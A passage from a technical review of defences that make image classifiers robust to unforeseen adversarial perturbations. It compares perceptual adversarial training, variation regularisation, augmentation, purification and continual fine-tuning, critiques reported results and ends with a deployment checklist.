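CAS takes about a twentieth of the time of methods that run every attack. But random choice is just as fast and gains 17.9 points, compared with 18.3 for CAS, a difference of about one standard deviation between runs. On SVHN, CAS has a larger lead over random choice, at 1.9 points.

Random choice had a union accuracy below 1% in the comparison by Laidlaw and colleagues. The two studies used different attacks and scores, but the starting point may also matter, since Wang and colleagues began with a network that already resisted Lp noise. In a preliminary test, they fine-tuned on one attack at a time. Lp training improved accuracy under most of the other attacks, while training on most non-Lp attacks reduced accuracy under Lp attacks. This is a reason to start with Lp training and add other attacks later.

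All these fine-tuning scores were measured on attacks used in training. Kang and colleagues concluded that adding more attacks to training does not easily improve robustness to attacks left out of it. Their joint L∞ and L2 training gained almost nothing over training on L2 alone.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the list of attacks with one broad perturbation set, containing every image that a neural network measures as similar to the original. The measure is LPIPS. To compute it, run an image through a convolutional network and record the outputs of each layer l. At every position, scale the vector of channel values to length 1, then divide the whole layer by the square root of its width times its height. Joining all layers gives one long vector φ(x), and the distance between two images is

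$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) minimises the worst loss over all images x′ with perceptual distance d(x, x′) ≤ ε from the original image x. The distance d can be computed with a separate network, such as AlexNet, or with the classifier being trained.

This set has no simple projection, so the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) adds a penalty for leaving it:

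$$\max_{x'}\;L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

The full attack searches for a suitable λ and then returns the image to the allowed set. Training uses a faster version that skips both steps, so some training images lie slightly outside the set. PAT takes only slightly longer than ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it took a quarter as long as training on four attacks with the average or max loss.

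#### Whether LPIPS matches what people see

In a test with about 14,000 judgements, people saw two images for one second each and said whether they were the same. An attack's average LPIPS distance, measured with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Sen and colleagues had found that distances between network features did not match their participants' judgements. Both findings can hold, because the correlation compares averages for whole attacks, which hide disagreements about individual images.

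#### Results on five attacks

On ImageNet-100, PAT clearly improves accuracy under warping and recolouring. The table shows the version that uses the classifier's own features.

| Training | Unaltered images | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColor | Mean of the five | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 22.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 39.5% | 12.3% |
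| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 46.4% | 32.5% |

PAT does slightly worse than L2 training on the three noise-like attacks but better on the other two. This lead matters most for the union of the attacks, where weakness to warps limits L2 training.

The paper overstates PAT's lead over the L2-trained network in mean accuracy on attacks unseen in training. It reports a mean of 31.5% for the L2-trained network, but the four accuracies in its table average 39.2%. The published averages for the networks trained on a single attack appear to be the sum of four accuracies divided by five. PAT's lead is therefore about 7 points, not 15. The union figures do not have this problem.

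PAT does not withstand LPA, the strongest attack on its own perturbation set, which reduces the network in the table to 2.4% accuracy and the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8%. PAT is therefore better understood as a way to gain some robustness to warps and colour changes than as a defence against every change people would overlook.

#### Results on ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT on the eight core attacks, again with ImageNet-100.

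| Training | Unaltered images | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2, 4,800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Their main text lists UA2 as 26.2% for PAT and 22.6% for the best Lp baseline, but their table lists that baseline at 25.0%, so the gain is 1.2 points, not 3.6. PAT is still the better choice, because its accuracy on unaltered images is also 3.4 points higher.

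The small gain is not surprising, because PAT trains a network against changes that are small in LPIPS, whereas attacks such as Kaleidoscope and Snow put visible objects over the image. Laidlaw and colleagues place visible patches outside their threat model.

### Penalising variation in the network's features

The last row of that table adds a penalty from Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a final part that turns features into a label. Training minimises

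$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

The second term, the variation, is the largest distance between the features of any two images that the training attacker can make from the same original. For an Lp ball, PGD can search for both images at once. A network with small variation computes almost the same features for all the images the attacker can make from one original, even where it already labels them correctly.

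The theory connects this to unseen attacks through an expansion function, which limits how much the variation can grow when the attacker moves from the perturbations used in training to a larger set. If such a function exists, small variation in training limits the extra loss under the new attack. The 2022 bound assumes that the new perturbation set contains the old one. This holds when an L2 attacker increases the radius, but usually fails when an attacker switches from noise to warping.

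Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, remove this assumption. For attacks with sets S₁ and S₂, where S₁ causes the higher loss, they prove that with probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in S_1(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in S_2(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2\Big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

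Here h(x) is the vector of raw class scores, M₁ limits how fast the loss changes with those scores, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. With M₂ = 1, 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, the last term is 0.014, so the bound usually depends mostly on the distances.

One of those distances depends on the unseen attack, so the developer cannot reduce it directly during training. The penalty lowers the known attack's term and may also lower the other, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The theorem also requires a loss that is bounded and changes smoothly with the scores. Cross-entropy does not qualify because it has no upper bound, and the error count does not qualify because it jumps when the predicted class changes. The bound is therefore a reason to try the penalty, but it does not certify that the finished network is robust.

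Adding variation regularisation to PAT raised UA2 by 3.3 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.6. By Goodfellow's rule, the regularisation improves overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than 5.6/(5.6 + 3.3), or 63%, of the inputs.

### Combining Lp training with PixMix

PixMix augments training data by blending photographs with fractals and other structured pictures. It needs no attack, so it takes little compute. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with L∞ training on CIFAR-10.

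| Training | Unaltered images | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix only | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

PixMix improves both columns at both radii. The network trained at 4/255 with PixMix beats the one trained at 8/255 without it by 3.7 points of UA2 and 7.1 points on unaltered images. The blended pictures may prepare the network for overlays such as Wood and Kaleidoscope, but this is only a plausible explanation without the accuracy under each attack.

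Augmentation can also help without adversarial training. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, raised an ImageNet ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 6.1% and its accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 78.6%. L∞ training at 2/255 gave about the same UA2, 6.4%, but lowered that accuracy to 69.1%. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods designed for random corruptions, gave a UA2 of only 1.8%.

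### Better pretraining and larger networks

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared two generations of ConvNeXt, neither of them adversarially trained. The second generation adds a new normalisation layer and self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from images without labels.

| Parameters | V1, unaltered | V1, UA2 | V2, unaltered | V2, UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 82.1% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 9.8% |
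| 89 million | 83.8% | 9.7% | 84.9% | 14.9% |
| 198 million | 84.3% | 10.6% | 85.8% | 19.1% |

V2 is better at every size, and its lead is greatest between the largest networks compared. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the pretraining from that of the new layer, but a developer who chooses V2 gets both. Making the network larger does not always help, since the still larger V2-huge scores 17.7% in the main results, below the 198-million-parameter model.

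Without adversarial training, ConvNeXt V2 still fails under small L∞ noise, so it is a poor defence against attackers who can edit individual pixels. The L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base also score higher on UA2 than any network in this table.

#### Features from diffusion models

Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, use a diffusion model as the pretrained network. They add noise to the image, pass it through the frozen model, take the output of one internal block and train a small classifier on it. Without adversarial training, one version has 74.3% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 39.0% under ten-step PGD.

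The CIFAR-10 results cast doubt on the attacks. One network has 44.38% accuracy under APGD but 56.00% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes APGD, so on the same images and at the same strength, accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher. Another network's accuracy falls from 59.55% under APGD to 4.00% under AutoAttack. The random noise that the method adds to each image can also mislead gradient attacks. The method is easy enough to try, but these figures do not establish that it is robust, and the classification tests cover only Lp attacks.

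### Purifying images before classification

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the attack from the image. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. This suits attacks that add noise, but not attacks that warp the image, because removing noise does not move the displaced pixels back.

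Nan and colleagues therefore search for both the original image x and the attacker's hidden variables δ. Given an attacked image x_adv and a known type of change A, their method, NAPPure, minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\|D(x+\sigma n)-x\|_2^2+\lambda_1\phi(\delta)+\lambda_2\|x_{\text{adv}}-A(x,\delta)\|_2^2.$$

The first term checks that x looks like a normal image by using a diffusion model D to remove the random noise σn. The second discourages implausibly large changes, where φ now stands for their size. The third requires that applying the change to x reproduces the received image. NAPPure takes 500 steps for each image.

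The table shows accuracy under attack on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The "joint" version tries a combination of all four types, without information about which one the attacker used.

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Warp | Added noise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 59.4% | 69.7% | 23.1% | 79.1% | 57.8% |
| NAPPure, told the attack type | 66.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| NAPPure, joint | 60.5% | 76.4% | 25.4% | 76.6% | 59.7% |

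Most of NAPPure's advantage depends on knowing the attack type. Without that knowledge, its lead under warping is 2.3 points, about the size of the sampling error for 512 images. The joint version did better on traffic signs, averaging 59.3% against DiffPure's 47.6%. But the attacks were of the four types it was built to undo, so the test does not cover unforeseen attacks.

The figures for added noise also look too high. At the L∞ radius used, 8/255, both DiffPure and NAPPure exceed the RobustBench record of 73.71%. Nan and colleagues use APGD on the cross-entropy loss, one of AutoAttack's four components. An attack through a long, random purification process can easily stall, so a developer should treat these accuracies as upper limits until an adaptive attack confirms them.

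### Updating a deployed classifier

The methods so far can all produce a classifier that stays fixed after deployment. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), a position paper led by Sihui Dai, argues that they don't tell a defender what to do once an attack succeeds. An attacker can keep using the same weakness until someone repairs it, so defenders should also aim to repair it quickly.

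The paper proposes a simplified problem called continual adaptive robustness. The defender learns of new attacks one at a time and has a grace period after each, during which the loss under the union of known attacks may rise to a limit δ_unknown. Afterwards the loss must return below a stricter limit, δ_known. For example, a team might accept 20% union accuracy for two days after a new attack appears and require 40% from then on. Training that carries over to unseen attacks helps meet the first limit, and quick updates that do not undo earlier ones help meet the second.

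The defence in the 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues trains a classifier for 100 epochs on the attacks known at the start, then fine-tunes it for 10 epochs whenever a new one appears. Fine-tuning only on the new attack is simple but can destroy robustness to the old ones. One remedy is to keep sampling the old attacks, each in proportion to its recent loss. If two attacks had losses of 1.5 and 0.5, the first would supply 75% of the batches.

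Dai and colleagues add a penalty on the largest distance between the class scores of an attacked image and those of the original. This is close to variation regularisation. If both use the same outputs, the variation is between one and two times this distance, by the triangle inequality. In sequences of attacks that included L2 noise, StAdv and ReColor, the penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 points compared with the same procedure without it. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the gain was up to 7.85 points. Penalising changes under random noise takes less compute and helps in initial training, but fine-tuning needs the attack-based penalty.

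The procedure begins when the defender learns of an attack. On a live service, somebody first has to notice the misclassified images, label them and work out how the attacker made them. Each of these steps may take longer than the ten epochs of fine-tuning.

### Which gains have survived strong testing

Lp training has the strongest evidence of robustness, because many groups have attacked it with AutoAttack and adaptive methods. Those attacks tested accuracy inside the Lp ball, but the evidence for its gains on warps and overlays comes from weaker searches for adversarial examples.

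Only some of the robustness reported for perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is well supported. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure robustness to L∞ and L2 attacks, so those results are fairly reliable. PAT's larger gains, on StAdv and ReColor, were each measured with a single attack and are less certain. Its robustness to LPA is close to zero.

MNG's UA2 was measured with the same fixed-step PGD that greatly overstated DINOv2's accuracy in the L∞ ball. In the CIFAR-100 test by Xie and colleagues, MNG kept little robustness to L∞ noise under a stronger search. The gains from PixMix, CutMix and ConvNeXt V2 were also measured with fixed-step PGD. They may well be real, since they appear at several radii or network sizes, but running APGD on the hidden variables would check them with little compute. Purification and diffusion features have the weakest support, because their published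 results include signs that the attacks did not work properly.

### An order of choices for a team that must deploy

It makes sense to start with changes that don't reduce accuracy on unaltered images, and to add the others only if attackers are common or successful attacks do serious harm.

1. Choose a modern pretrained network of a size the service can afford, and train it with augmentation. ConvNeXt V2 and CutMix both improved accuracy on unaltered images as well as UA2.
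2. Work out whether adversarial training is worthwhile. On ImageNet-100, PAT loses 13.7 points on unaltered images and gains 23.0 points of UA2 compared with ordinary training. If all errors matter equally, attackers must supply more than 37% of the inputs to justify it. If an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 6%. L∞ training has almost the same thresholds.
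3. If it is worthwhile, begin with a moderate L2 or L∞ radius, and add PixMix or generated images. A team whose attackers can edit image files should not skip this step on the strength of a good UA2 score.
4. Fine-tune briefly on the attacks the service expects, such as crops and borders for a video filter. Choosing one at random for each update is a good default. Keep Lp attacks in the mixture, and hold back a few different kinds of attack for testing.
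5. If the held-back warps or colour changes still cause many errors, try PAT. Add variation regularisation only if the further loss on unaltered images is acceptable.
6. Consider purification when the likely types of change are known and the service can spend hundreds of steps on an image. Test the purifier and classifier together with an adaptive attack before relying on them.
7. Prepare for updates before launch. Save successful attacks with their correct labels, rehearse a fine-tuning run, and retest every earlier attack before releasing the new version.

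The team needs its own measurements for the second step, because the trade-off between the two accuracies depends on the network and the attacks. A team that faces few attackers and whose errors do little harm may need only the first and last steps.
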